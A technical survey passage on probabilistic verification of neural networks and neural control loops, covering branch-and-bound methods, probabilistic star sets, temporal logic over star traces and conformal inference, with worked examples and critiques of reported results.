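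Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and, for ReLU networks, complete. Computing the polytope probabilities precisely takes too long in high dimensions, so they use Monte Carlo estimates. The resulting certificates are statistical, with a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. Integrating over polytopes is a weak point of both BaB-prob and StarV, but BaB-prob's results come with a stated confidence level.

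The tests ask whether a network keeps the correct answer with a probability of at least 95% when small Gaussian noise affects its input, with a limit of 120 seconds per query. They compare two versions of BaB-prob with the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Input splitting | Neuron splitting (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classification (safenlp) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
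| MNIST digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 images, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |

The last row refers to the network with 32 channels. Splitting inputs works better with five inputs, but splitting neurons works far better with hundreds. The method also works for non-Gaussian distributions, though the experiments use only Gaussian noise. They don't include ProbStars, and because they test a threshold of 95%, they provide little evidence about rare violations.

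### Boxes from regression trees

Li and colleagues (April 2026) return to splitting the inputs but use samples to choose the cuts. Their algorithm picks the undecided box with the highest probability, samples points in it and checks which are safe. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it draws more samples and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the safety boundary. It then fits a regression tree, which predicts a value by repeatedly cutting the input space along one coordinate at a time. The leaves of the tree are new boxes whose sides tend to follow the boundary. CROWN then checks each box. Because the samples only guide the cuts, an unlucky sample can widen the enclosure but cannot make it incorrect.

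The boxes, which Li and colleagues call probabilistic hulls, require Gaussian inputs. If the inputs are correlated, the method rotates the boxes to match the covariance. It works with any activation function that CROWN handles.

Li and colleagues compare their method with ProbStars, using a filtering threshold of 10⁻⁵ for both. For property 2, their method gives a narrower interval on all nine networks. On network 1-6, its interval has a width of 0.015 and takes 47 seconds to compute on a GPU, while the ProbStar interval has a width of 0.063 and takes 316 seconds on a CPU. Without parallel computing, their method takes 124 seconds and ProbStars take 2,840 seconds.

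Both widths seem to include the 0.0134 of probability outside the input box. The narrowest intervals in the hull experiments, on networks with the tanh activation function, are 0.0135 wide, which leaves almost nothing undecided inside the box. Without the outside part, the hull interval for network 1-6 is only 0.0019 wide. The table below converts the hull results into violation probabilities inside the box and puts them next to the zonotope results:

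| Network | Weighted zonotopes | Probabilistic hulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | [0, 0.0200] | [0, 0.0019] |
| 2-2 | [0.0042, 0.0809] | [0.0084, 0.0625] |
| 2-9 | [0, 0.0775] | [0.00006, 0.0325] |
| 3-1 | [0.0165, 0.0879] | [0.0279, 0.0633] |
| 3-6 | [0.0167, 0.1111] | [0.0178, 0.0716] |
| 3-7 | [0.00006, 0.1361] | [0.0001, 0.0630] |
| 4-1 | [0.00001, 0.0535] | [0.00005, 0.0249] |
| 4-7 | [0.0129, 0.1056] | [0.0207, 0.0731] |
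| 5-3 | [0, 0.0394] | [0, 0.0132] |

The hull enclosures are narrower on every network, but they took 47 to 386 seconds on a GPU, compared with 40 to 52 seconds for the zonotope runs on an older setup.

The experiments favour the hulls in some ways. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on network 1-6, where the method also does best. Their branch-and-bound baseline timed out after two hours on all nine networks, but it always splits a box by halving its longest side. This is the simplest splitting rule that Boetius and colleagues tried, and not the fastest, so these timeouts don't show that hulls beat their full algorithm.

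On the rocket lander, Li and colleagues raised the threshold to 10⁻³ for both methods. The hull intervals were again narrower (0.08 to 0.65 wide, compared with 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar), but an interval 0.65 wide is of little use. The weighted zonotopes gave widths between 0.0006 and 0.034 on these queries in under 90 seconds.

### What full enumeration still offers

None of the enclosures can measure the probability of a rare violation. For network 5-3, full enumeration gives a violation probability of about two in a billion, while the zonotopes and hulls give upper bounds of 0.039 and 0.013. Even with filtering, ProbStars give a higher lower bound than zonotopes or hulls on all nine networks.

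This advantage depends on the accuracy of StarV's integrals, which is in doubt because StarV and Monte Carlo sampling disagree on network 1-6. A tight enclosure could settle the disagreement, but the hull upper bound of 0.0019 is too loose, at about 200 times StarV's value, which is already higher than the Monte Carlo estimate.

Full enumeration also returns every violating input, as a list of polytopes. A branch-and-bound verifier returns some boxes that certainly violate the property and others it couldn't decide. On network 1-6, the boxes that the hull method proves unsafe have a total probability of 0 to six decimal places, although full enumeration finds tens of thousands of unsafe sets. The hull method would give an engineer no counterexamples for repairing that network.

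ProbStar output sets can also be reused because they don't depend on the property. Checking a second property takes only an intersection and an integral for each set that reaches the new unsafe region, and a new mean or covariance requires only new integrals. Branch-and-bound boxes follow the boundary of one property, so a new property requires a new search. The zonotope method also keeps output sets that a user can test against several properties, although cuts that suit one property may be too coarse for another. Reusing ProbStars requires storing every output set, and there can be hundreds of thousands.

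## Closed-loop control and large linear systems (2024 to 2025)

A network that steers a machine runs at every time step, and each output changes the state it receives next. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) describes such a *closed loop* as a pair of functions. The controller, here a neural network, computes a control input from the current state of the physical system, or plant. The plant then computes its next state from the old state and the control input. StarV's probabilistic mode covers loops with a linear plant,

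x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t,

where x_t is the state at step t, u_t is the output of a ReLU controller, and A and B are fixed matrices.

The propagation method comes from ordinary star sets. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) presented an exact and an over-approximate algorithm for closed-loop control systems and used them to search for initial conditions under which a system is safe. ProbStars add a Gaussian distribution over the initial state, so the verifier can compute the probability of an unsafe state at each step.

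### One step of the loop

Suppose the possible states at step t form the ProbStar ⟨c, V, P, N⟩. The controller's ReLUs split it into branches. On branch k, the control input is c_k + V_k α, and α satisfies P_k, which consists of P and the inequalities from the new splits. The state and the control input are both affine functions of the same α, so the next state is

A(c + Vα) + B(c_k + V_k α) = (Ac + Bc_k) + (AV + BV_k)α.

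The next set on this branch is therefore the ProbStar ⟨Ac + Bc_k, AV + BV_k, P_k, N⟩, which the verifier feeds back into the controller. The variables α describe the initial state at every time step, so extra time steps, like extra layers, add constraints to the integral but no variables. The sets along one branch form a *ProbStar trace*, a sequence with one ProbStar per time step, all sharing the same predicate variables.

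The matrices A and B usually come from sampling a differential equation. In *NNV*, for example, Tran and colleagues sample a cruise-control model every 0.1 seconds and hold the control input constant between samples. The sets are exact at the sampling times, but the analysis would miss a violation that begins and ends between two samples.

### A scalar loop worked by hand

Take the loop

x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t − 0.5 ReLU(x_t − 1).

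Without control, the state would grow by 20% at every step. The controller is a single neuron that counteracts this growth once the state exceeds 1. The initial state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/3, on the interval from 0 to 2, so α equals x₀ and the input mass is 0.9973.

At the first step, the neuron is inactive if x₀ ≤ 1, which gives x₁ = 1.2x₀, and active otherwise, which gives x₁ = 0.7x₀ + 0.5. In the active case x₁ lies between 1.2 and 1.9, so the neuron stays active at the second step. In the inactive case x₁ lies between 0 and 1.2, so the set splits again where 1.2x₀ = 1, at x₀ = 0.833. After two steps there are three branches:

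| Initial states | Neuron at the two steps | x₂ | Range of x₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.833 | inactive, inactive | 1.44x₀ | 0 to 1.2 | 0.307 |
| 0.833 to 1 | inactive, active | 0.84x₀ + 0.5 | 1.2 to 1.34 | 0.191 |
| 1 to 2 | active, active | 0.49x₀ + 0.85 | 1.34 to 1.83 | 0.499 |

Suppose the state is unsafe at 1.536 or above. Only the last branch reaches that value, and 0.49x₀ + 0.85 ≥ 1.536 means x₀ ≥ 1.4, which is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The probability that x₂ is unsafe is Φ(3) − Φ(1.2) = 0.9987 − 0.8849, or about 0.114.

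The result depends on preserving the relationship between x₀ and the control input. If a verifier stored the control input as a separate set, it would keep only the neuron's output range, 0 to 1. Combining any output in that range with any x₀ puts x₁ between −0.5 and 2.4, when the true range is 0 to 1.9. Repeating this at the next step puts x₂ between −1.3 and 2.88, when the true range is 0 to 1.83. The probabilities would also be wrong if the control input had its own independent copy of the Gaussian. The computed probability of x₁ exceeding 1.9 would be at least 0.019, although the state never exceeds 1.9.

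Tran and colleagues report that polyhedra can give very loose sets in control loops. They explain that star sets avoid this because the same predicate variables define both the state and the control input.

### Branches and filtering over time

In the scalar loop only one branch splits at each step, so there are t + 1 branches after t steps. Growth is usually faster, because every surviving branch passes through the whole controller again at each step and can split many times. The cruise controller in *NNV* has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons, so a set passes through 5,000 ReLUs over 50 steps, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

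Filtering works as it does within a single network, and the discarded probability accumulates over time as well as over layers. In the scalar loop with a threshold of 0.2, the filter behaves as follows:

- After step 1, both branches have probability 0.499 and survive.
- After step 2, the filter drops the middle branch and loses 0.191.
- At step 3, the lowest branch splits into pieces of 0.178 and 0.129, and the filter drops both. The total loss is now 0.499.

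The bounds on the probability that x₂ ≥ 1.536 are then 0.114 and 0.305. Exactly the same initial states (x₀ ≥ 1.4) reach 1.5752 or more at step 3, so the true probability is still 0.114, but the upper bound rises to 0.612. The loss stops growing after that because the neuron stays active on the one remaining branch and never splits it again.

A controller that brings many initial states to the same operating point may cause most of the splitting in the early steps. If the state keeps crossing the boundaries between ReLU patterns, the branches keep splitting, and a fixed threshold eventually discards most of the probability.

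### Process noise

Wind, sensor errors and uneven roads disturb a real plant at every step. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) models such effects with a term w in a linear plant Ax + Bu + Cw and bounds the states for every w in a given box, without assigning probabilities. The StarV tool paper describes no such noise term, and the only randomness in its loops is in the initial state.

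The ProbStar format could represent Gaussian noise exactly. At each step, the verifier would add predicate variables for w_t, with their own block in the covariance matrix, and matching columns to V. The rules for affine maps and splits would stay the same.

The difficulty is integrating over so many variables. The cruise-control model has six state variables (position, velocity and acceleration for each of two cars). Independent noise on all six would add 300 variables over 50 steps, and noise on the two accelerations alone would add 100. Botev expects his method to handle roughly 100 variables, so the second case would reach that limit and the first would exceed it.

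Truncating the noise would also require wide limits. If each of the 300 variables is limited to three standard deviations either side of its mean, the probability that all of them stay within their limits is 0.9973³⁰⁰, or about 0.44, so the analysis would leave out more than half of the probability. Limits of 4.5 standard deviations would reduce the omitted probability to about 0.2%.

Noise also creates more branches. In the scalar loop, suppose the first step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, truncated at ±0.3. If x₀ = 1, x₁ can be as low as 0.9, so the branch with x₀ ≥ 1 splits at the second step, giving four branches instead of three. The new boundary is the slanted line 0.7x₀ + w₀ = 0.5, so the probability of each piece is a two-dimensional integral rather than a difference of two normal CDF values.

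A linear plant without a network would be much easier to analyze. A program could find the distribution of the state at one time step by merging all the past noise into a single Gaussian vector. It can't do this with a ReLU controller, because each split constrains the noise up to that point.

### Linear systems with thousands of variables

Without a controller network, the reachable set of the system x_{t+1} = Ax_t never splits. The state at step t is AᵗC₀ + AᵗVα, where C₀ is the initial centre, so a single ProbStar represents all reachable states at each step. The difficulty is the size of A, which can have thousands of rows when it comes from a model of a building, a circuit or heat flow. With 10,000 state variables, Aᵗ may have 100 million entries and take up 800 MB in double precision.

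A safety property usually concerns only a few combinations of the state variables. If the unsafe region is Gx ≤ g, the program needs only GAᵗC₀ and GAᵗV. With one inequality and five uncertain initial variables, these are six numbers per time step.

Krylov subspace methods can find these numbers without ever forming Aᵗ. For a column v of V, the program multiplies repeatedly by A to get v, Av, A²v and so on, and makes the results orthogonal as it goes. After k rounds it has k orthonormal vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Q, and a small k × k matrix H = QᵀAQ. It then uses

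GAᵗv ≈ ‖v‖ (GQ)Hᵗe₁,

where e₁ is the vector (1, 0, …, 0). Only the small matrices GQ and H are needed for later time steps. This procedure is the Arnoldi iteration, and the Lanczos iteration is a cheaper version for symmetric A. If the system is a differential equation, the matrix exponential of Ht takes the place of Hᵗ.

Qing Liu (2024) applied this approach to ProbStars in a master's thesis supervised by Tran, for discrete-time systems over a bounded number of steps. StarV includes the method, and the 2025 tool paper by Tran and colleagues reports verifying nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions, but gives no running times or error measurements for them. These dimensions are state variables, while the number of random variables in the integral depends only on the initial set.

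The approximation comes from replacing A with the small matrix H. In discrete time the formula is exact for t < k, apart from rounding, because Aᵗv then lies in the space spanned by the columns of Q. For later steps, the error slightly changes the coefficients of the inequalities on α. This matters most for rare events. Suppose the property fails when a Gaussian output exceeds its mean by a fixed margin, and the Krylov error makes the computed standard deviation 1% too large. The computed probability is then about 5% too high if the margin is two standard deviations, and about 29% too high if it is five. The error can go either way, so the result is an estimate, not a bound, unless the program also bounds the Krylov error and moves the threshold to allow for it.

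### Why the plant must be linear

The method requires the state to be an affine function of α on every branch. A nonlinear plant violates this requirement at the first step. For example, a robot that drives at speed v with heading γ moves forward by v cos γ per second. If both are uncertain, the pairs (v, γ) for which it moves forward at least one metre in one second form a region with a curved boundary, which is the same problem that sigmoid neurons cause. The next pass through the controller would add more curved boundaries. The method would still work for a plant that switches between finitely many linear modes, provided that linear inequalities determine the switching, because the verifier could split on the mode as it does on a ReLU.

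For nonlinear plants, NNV encloses the true states by combining star sets for the controller with zonotopes for the plant. As with the triangle relaxation, the verifier could compute only a lower and an upper bound on the violation probability. The gap between them would probably widen as each step adds more error.

A linear model can also miss violations in the real system. Tran and colleagues trained the cruise controller on a linear model and found it safe for some ranges of the lead car's initial speed. When they used a continuous-time model with a small friction term instead, every case they tested became unsafe, which they call surprising. At 30 m/s, the friction slows a car by only about 0.045 m/s², which shortens the distance it travels by roughly half a metre over the five seconds they analysed. A violation probability computed from the linear model would not show this sensitivity.

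### Monitors that run alongside a robot

One way to work within the linear restriction is to analyse only the next few steps and rebuild the model as the system moves. *Perception-based Runtime Monitoring and Verification for Human-Robot Construction Systems* (Pramanik, Choi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small wheeled robot in a simulated apartment under construction. The robot detects workers with a depth camera and predicts their movements with a Kalman filter, which combines a motion model with noisy measurements. When an obstacle comes within 1.25 metres, the monitor computes ProbStars for the robot's next six steps and the probability that they overlap the obstacle.

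The robot's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. The monitor evaluates these at the current heading, which makes every step an affine map. This calculation involves no neural controller, so the sets never split. It takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.30 seconds for locating a worker. In one encounter, the computed probability of hitting a worker rose from 0.9% at the first step to 96.8% at the sixth.

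These percentages are hard to interpret as collision frequencies. The generators of the initial sets come from the sizes of the robot and the worker (1.79 metres for the worker), although the error in a worker's predicted position was only about 0.2 metres. With the heading frozen, the robot's state matrix is the identity, and there is no process noise, so the predicted spread of its position stays the same over the six steps. For the worker, the published algorithm applies the Kalman filter's measurement correction again at each future step, which shrinks the predicted spread when it should grow. Pramanik and colleagues do not compare the probabilities with how often the robot collided. The probabilities may still work as a warning signal that rises as the robot gets closer.

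Tran and colleagues cite a similar monitor for vehicles that Brown and four co-authors published in 2025. Both monitors derive linear motion models from LiDAR and camera data while the system is running. Neither was fully integrated into StarV when the tool paper appeared.

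## Temporal logic over probabilistic star sets (2025)

The closed-loop method computes the probability of an unsafe state at each time step, but many requirements concern several steps together. For example, engineers may accept a car briefly getting too close to the one in front, but not staying there. The probabilities for each step aren't enough to calculate how likely such a pattern is, because the same random initial state affects every step.

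A temporal logic is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Signal temporal logic (STL), which is common in robotics, combines inequalities on a system's state with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *pacSTL* (2025) notes that standard STL cannot express uncertainty, and extends it to reachable sets learned from data. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Complex Behaviors of Learning-enabled Systems*, by Tran, Choi and four colleagues, instead builds a logic on ProbStar traces. According to HSCC's *Accepted Papers* (2025), the paper passed a repeatability evaluation, which the conference required only of tool papers. StarV includes the logic under the name ProbStarTL.

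### Syntax and semantics

The simplest formula is a linear inequality p·x ≤ q on the state at one time step. ProbStarTL combines such inequalities with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators for time:

- "Next φ" holds if φ holds one step later.
- "Always φ over [a, b]" holds if φ holds at every step from a to b steps ahead.
- "Eventually φ over [a, b]" holds if φ holds at one or more of those steps. It is shorthand for "not always not φ".

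Intervals count from the current step, so in a nested formula the inner interval is counted from whichever step the outer operator is checking. STL also has an "until" operator, where "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. Because time in ProbStarTL is discrete and bounded, Tran and colleagues replace "until" with an equivalent combination of "always" and "eventually". Over the interval [0, 2], for example, "φ until ψ" means that ψ holds now, or φ holds now and ψ at the next step, or φ holds at the first two steps and ψ at the third.

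In most temporal logics, a formula is true or false for a single trajectory. A ProbStarTL formula applies to a whole ProbStar trace and defines a set of constraints on the predicate variables α. On one branch, the state at step t is c_t + V_t α, so the inequality p·x_t ≤ q becomes

(pV_t) α ≤ q − p·c_t.

This is the same substitution a verifier uses for an unsafe region, but the variables α are the same at every step, so the program can combine inequalities from different times. "And" and "always" add rows to one list of constraints, while "or" and "eventually" produce a union of polytopes. Negation reverses an inequality. The reversed inequality should be strict, but using a non-strict one changes the probability only if the row pV_t is all zeros, which happens when p·x_t is constant on that branch.

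### From a formula to a union of polytopes

The algorithm first rewrites the formula as alternatives joined by "or", each a set of inequalities joined by "and". Tran and colleagues call this the abstract disjunctive normal form. It depends only on the formula, so the same form works for every trace. The algorithm then substitutes a particular trace's centres and generators, which turns each alternative into a polytope in α and gives the computable disjunctive normal form. Each polytope is a ProbStar, and the probability that the trace satisfies the formula is the probability of the union of these ProbStars.

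In the scalar control loop, the initial state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/3. Suppose the formula is "eventually x ≥ 1.5 over [1, 2]", which has two alternatives:

x₁ ≥ 1.5 or x₂ ≥ 1.5.

Of the three branches, only the one with x₀ between 1 and 2 reaches 1.5 at either step. On that branch x₁ = 0.7x₀ + 0.5 and x₂ = 0.49x₀ + 0.85, so the alternatives become

x₀ ≥ 1.429 or x₀ ≥ 1.327.

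Their probabilities are 0.098 and 0.162. The correct answer is 0.162, because every initial state in the first set is also in the second. Once the state reaches 1.5, the next state is at least 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.55, so a trajectory that satisfies the inequality at step 1 also satisfies it at step 2. Adding the probabilities would give 0.260, and treating the two steps as independent would give 0.244, both of which are too high.

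### Inclusion and exclusion

When alternatives overlap only partly, the exact method uses the inclusion-exclusion formula. If S₁ to S_n are the polytopes for one trace, then

P(S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_n) = sum of P(S_i) − sum of P(S_i ∩ S_j) + sum of P(S_i ∩ S_j ∩ S_k) − …,

where each sum runs over all pairs, triples and so on. An intersection of polytopes is itself a polytope, so every term is a Gaussian integral of the kind that StarV already computes.

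As an example, consider the formula "eventually x lies between 1.3 and 1.5 over [1, 2]". On the branch with x₀ between 1 and 2, the alternatives are:

- At step 1, x₀ must lie between 1.143 and 1.429, which has probability 0.235.
- At step 2, x₀ must be at most 1.327, which has probability 0.336.

The two ranges overlap between 1.143 and 1.327, an interval with probability 0.170, so their union has probability 0.235 + 0.336 − 0.170 = 0.401.

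On the middle branch, x₂ = 0.84x₀ + 0.5, which lies in the band if x₀ is between 0.952 and 1. This range has probability 0.057. As in a single network, the probabilities of different branches add up, so the total is 0.401 + 0.057 = 0.458. The verifier therefore needs inclusion-exclusion only for alternatives on the same branch.

This addition is correct only if each polytope includes the constraints of the whole trace, including splits after the step in question. The two branches with x₀ below 1 have the same set at step 1 because they separate only at step 2. On that set, the event x₁ ≥ 1.1 requires x₀ ≥ 0.917 and has probability 0.099. Using only the constraints known at step 1 would count this probability twice, once for each branch. The later split puts all of these initial states in the middle branch, so the full constraints give the event probability 0 on the lowest branch and 0.099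 on the middle one.

### The number of terms

The inclusion-exclusion formula for a union of n polytopes has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. "Eventually" over steps 0 to 10 gives 11 alternatives and 2,047 terms on each branch. Extending the interval to step 30 gives 31 alternatives and about 2.1 billion terms. Many of the intersections may be empty, and once the program finds an empty one, it can skip every intersection that adds more polytopes to it. This doesn't help when the alternatives overlap heavily, as they do when a system stays in the same condition for a long time.

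Rounding and sampling errors can also make the result useless, because the formula adds and subtracts many similar numbers. If all 31 alternatives describe the same set of initial states and each integral has an independent relative error of 0.01%, the errors in the 2.1 billion terms would combine to about 4.6 times the true probability.

Some formulas are difficult to handle even before the program computes any probability. For example, "always over [0, 10], eventually over [0, 5], x ≥ 1.5" means that for each of the first 11 steps, x must be at least 1.5 at that step or one of the next five. Listing the alternatives directly means choosing one of six steps for each of the 11, which gives 6¹¹, or about 363 million. Many are redundant, but a program would have to find and remove those first.

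The approximate method of Tran and colleagues computes only lower and upper bounds from the computable normal form. Tran gives the largest single P(S_i) as a lower bound. The sum of all the P(S_i) is a valid upper bound, since the probability of a union can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of its parts. In the band example, the bounds on the last branch are 0.336 and 0.571. Adding the middle branch raises them to 0.393 and 0.628, and the true value is 0.458. The lower bound should be the sum of the largest probabilities on each branch. Taking the largest probability over all branches gives only 0.336, and this weaker bound can fall as further splits break the sets into smaller pieces.

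If the program filtered the traces, the upper bound must also include the discarded probability, just as it does for a single network.

Another exact method often takes less computation. When each alternative is a single inequality, the negation of "eventually" is an "always" formula, which defines one polytope. For "eventually x ≥ 1.5", the program can compute the probability that x₁ and x₂ both stay below 1.5 and subtract it from the branch's probability. On the last branch these are 0.336 and 0.499, which gives 0.162. This takes one extra integral, however long the interval is.

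A formula about a condition that lasts several steps needs a different shortcut. Suppose the formula holds when the distance between two cars is unsafe at some step s from 0 to 30 and for the next five steps. This gives 31 overlapping alternatives, one for each s. A verifier could add to each one after the first the condition that the distance was safe at step s − 1. The union stays the same, because every unsafe period that lasts at least six steps has a first step. Two alternatives can then overlap only if the cars leave the unsafe distance and return to it, so their starting steps must be at least seven apart. This reduces the number of terms from 2.1 billion to 2,036 per branch. Tran and colleagues do not describe either shortcut.

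### A temporal formula as a neural network

The closest earlier method is in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023), which verifies STL formulas on closed loops by turning each formula into a ReLU network. Hoxha and Fainekos worked on both this paper and ProbStarTL.

The method uses the quantitative version of STL, which gives each trajectory a *robustness* value, a signed margin by which it satisfies or violates the formula. The robustness of x_t ≥ 1.5 is x_t − 1.5. "And" and "always" take the minimum robustness of their parts, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. If the result is positive, the formula holds.

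A ReLU network can compute these minima exactly, since

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)],

and a similar formula gives the maximum. For longer lists, Hashemi and colleagues arrange the comparisons in a binary tree, so the depth of the network grows only logarithmically with the length of the trajectory. In front of it they place a second network that computes the trajectory step by step from the initial state and copies all earlier states forward. The complete network takes an initial state as input and outputs one number, the robustness. Exact star set reachability then gives the range of robustness values, and if the lower end is positive, the formula holds for every initial state in the set.

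For "eventually x ≥ 1.5 over [1, 2]" in the scalar loop, the robustness ranges from −1.5 at x₀ = 0 to 0.4 at x₀ = 2, so the formula holds for some initial states and fails for others. The formula holds with probability 0.162, but this can't be determined from the range, because a different input distribution over the same interval would give the same range.

The network encoding does have one advantage for computing probabilities, because taking a maximum splits the set by which argument is larger, and the resulting pieces don't overlap. In the scalar loop, x₂ is larger than x₁ when x₀ is below 1.667. The initial states that satisfy the formula then fall into two ranges, 1.327 to 1.667 and 1.667 to 2. Their probabilities, 0.141 and 0.021, add to 0.162 without inclusion-exclusion. A ProbStar pushed through this network would replace the alternating sum with additional splits. Some of these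 splits would be wasted, because the encoding of the minimum also splits on the sign of x + y, which doesn't affect the answer.

ProbStarTL builds the traces without using the formula, so the verifier can build them once and check any number of formulas on them. The neurosymbolic method needs a new network and a new reachability run for each formula, but Hashemi and colleagues can handle a much wider range of systems. Their star-based method works when the plant is a ReLU network trained on data. For other nonlinear plants and activation functions, they bound how quickly the robustness can change with the initial state (its Lipschitz constant) and then check a sufficiently dense set of sampled states.

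### Cruise control with a probability of 0.9512

Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on an adaptive cruise controller, a network that adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The property comes from the paper by Hashemi and colleagues, and the robustness ranges come from the neurosymbolic method.

| Time steps | ProbStarTL probability | Time (s) | Robustness range | Time (s) |
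|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76.0 |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137.2 |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 | 24.1 to 44.3 | 356.7 |

ProbStarTL was 8 to 15 times faster. The robustness values are always at least 24, so the property holds for every initial state in the set that the neurosymbolic method analysed. If ProbStarTL started from the same set, the property holds with probability 1 given that the initial state lies in the set, and 0.9512 does not mean that the controller breaks the rule about 5% of the time.

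The figure of 0.9512 is then probably the input mass. A standard normal variable lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.98758, and the fourth power of this number is 0.9512. Four independent uncertain variables, such as the positions and speeds of the two cars, would produce this value. This would also explain why the probabilities are identical at all four horizons, since the input mass doesn't depend on the number of steps. Tran and colleagues do not give this explanation, though they describe the two sets of results as consistent.

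If so, the experiment is a fair test of speed on one controller and one property, but a weak test of the logic, since a user could compute the input mass by hand. It gives little evidence of whether StarV accurately computes the probability of a partly satisfied formula.

### A probability that falls with the horizon

Tran reports a more demanding test on a cruise controller. The safe distance is 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the following car, so "too close" is a linear inequality in the positions and the speed. The formula is

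eventually over [0, T]: too close, and always over [0, 5] too close.

The second part includes the current step, so the formula holds when the cars are too close for six consecutive steps, beginning no later than step T. Tran's slides paraphrase it as an "if" statement, in which an unsafe distance always persists for the next five steps. That is a different property, because it also holds for cars that never come too close. The formula describes a lasting violation, so its probability should be low under a good controller.

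| Horizon T | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

The first row describes a rare event, a violation in about one of every 300 million initial states.

The other two rows can't both be right if the controller and the initial distribution are the same. Every trajectory with a lasting violation that starts by step 20 also has one that starts by step 30, so the probability can't fall as T increases. In the scalar loop, the probability that x reaches 1.5 by step T rises as expected, from 0.065 for T = 0 to 0.098, 0.162 and 0.292 for T = 1, 2 and 3. For the cruise controller, the probability at T = 30 must be at least 0.01902, but the reported upper bound is 0.0125. That bound is too low by at least 0.0065, about a third of the value at T = 20.

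Tran's slides print the three intervals without comment and don't specify the controller or the initial distribution. The simplest explanation would be that the setup changed between runs. If it did not, there are at least three ways the error could have arisen, all of them conjecture:

- The filter may have discarded more traces at the longer horizon. This should only widen the interval, because the discarded probability belongs in the upper bound. But StarV's filtered intervals for ACAS Xu have also excluded the correct value, and the same fault could occur here.
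- The integrals may be less accurate, since a longer trace adds more constraints to each polytope.
- The program may have cut the traces off at step T. Checking the formula at step T requires the states up to step T + 5, as the definition of a formula's horizon by Hashemi and colleagues makes clear. If the program checks only the steps that exist, a single unsafe state at the last step counts as a lasting violation. Cars that come too close around step 20 and recover before step 25 would then satisfy the formula at T = 20 but not at T = 30.

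The third explanation would cause a fall even if the integrals were exact, and anyone with the code could check it by extending the traces by five steps. The HSCC repeatability evaluation doesn't settle the question, because a program can reliably reproduce a wrong number.

Simulation could also settle the question with little compute, because these probabilities are not small. With 100,000 random initial states, a probability of 0.019 would produce about 1,900 lasting violations, with a standard deviation of 43, while 0.0125 would produce about 1,250. Checking the same trajectories at both horizons would also show how many violations begin after step 20, and therefore how much the probability should rise.

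## Conformal and data-driven reachable sets (2020 to 2026)

Simulation needs only a program that can run the system. It works for nonlinear plants, for noise at every time step and for inputs that aren't Gaussian, none of which StarV's control loops cover. Since 2020, several groups have turned simulated trajectories into reachable sets with a statistical guarantee. Most of this work relies on *conformal inference*, which uses held-out samples to find an error bound that holds for a new sample with a chosen probability.

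### Split conformal inference

Suppose we measure the size of a model's prediction error on 999 samples that were not used to fit it, and call these errors the calibration scores. If these samples and the next one are drawn independently from the same distribution, the next sample's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 scores. It is therefore among the 990 smallest with probability 99%, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration score. That calibration score serves as a 99% error bound. The argument holds for any distribution and any model, but a less accurate model gives a larger bound.

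For m calibration scores and a miss rate ε, the bound is the score at position

ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

in ascending order. If no scores tie, the coverage is at least 1 − ε and exceeds it by at most 1/(m + 1). Because ℓ cannot exceed m, a miss rate of ε needs at least 1/ε − 1 scores, which is 99 for a rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. The "split" in the name is the separation between the samples that fit the model and those that calibrate it. A model's errors on its own training data are usually too small.

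The 99% is an average over calibration sets, so the bound from any one set may have higher or lower coverage. Over repeated draws of the calibration set, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, here 990 and 10. About 90% of calibration sets give a coverage between 98.4% and 99.5%, and about 46% give less than 99%. A user who wants more confidence in a particular bound can choose a higher-ranked score. With the 995th smallest, the coverage is at least 99% for about 97% of calibration sets.

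### An early use on temporal logic

An early application to verification came from Fan, Qin and Deshmukh (2020), in *Probabilistic Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Conformal Regression*. They treat a system with a neural controller as a black box. Each run depends on a few uncertain parameters, such as the starting position, and the resulting trajectory has an STL robustness value. For a region of parameters, their algorithm does the following:

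1. It simulates 40 to 100 random parameter values from the region and computes the robustness of each trajectory.
2. It fits a polynomial or a small neural network to half of the results, to predict robustness from the parameters.
3. It computes a conformal error bound d from the other half.
4. It finds the smallest and largest predictions over the region and widens this range by d.

If the widened range is entirely positive, a random parameter from the region satisfies the formula with at least 95% probability, the level they used. If it is entirely negative, the formula fails with at least that probability. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the region in two and repeats the process on each part, down to a minimum size.

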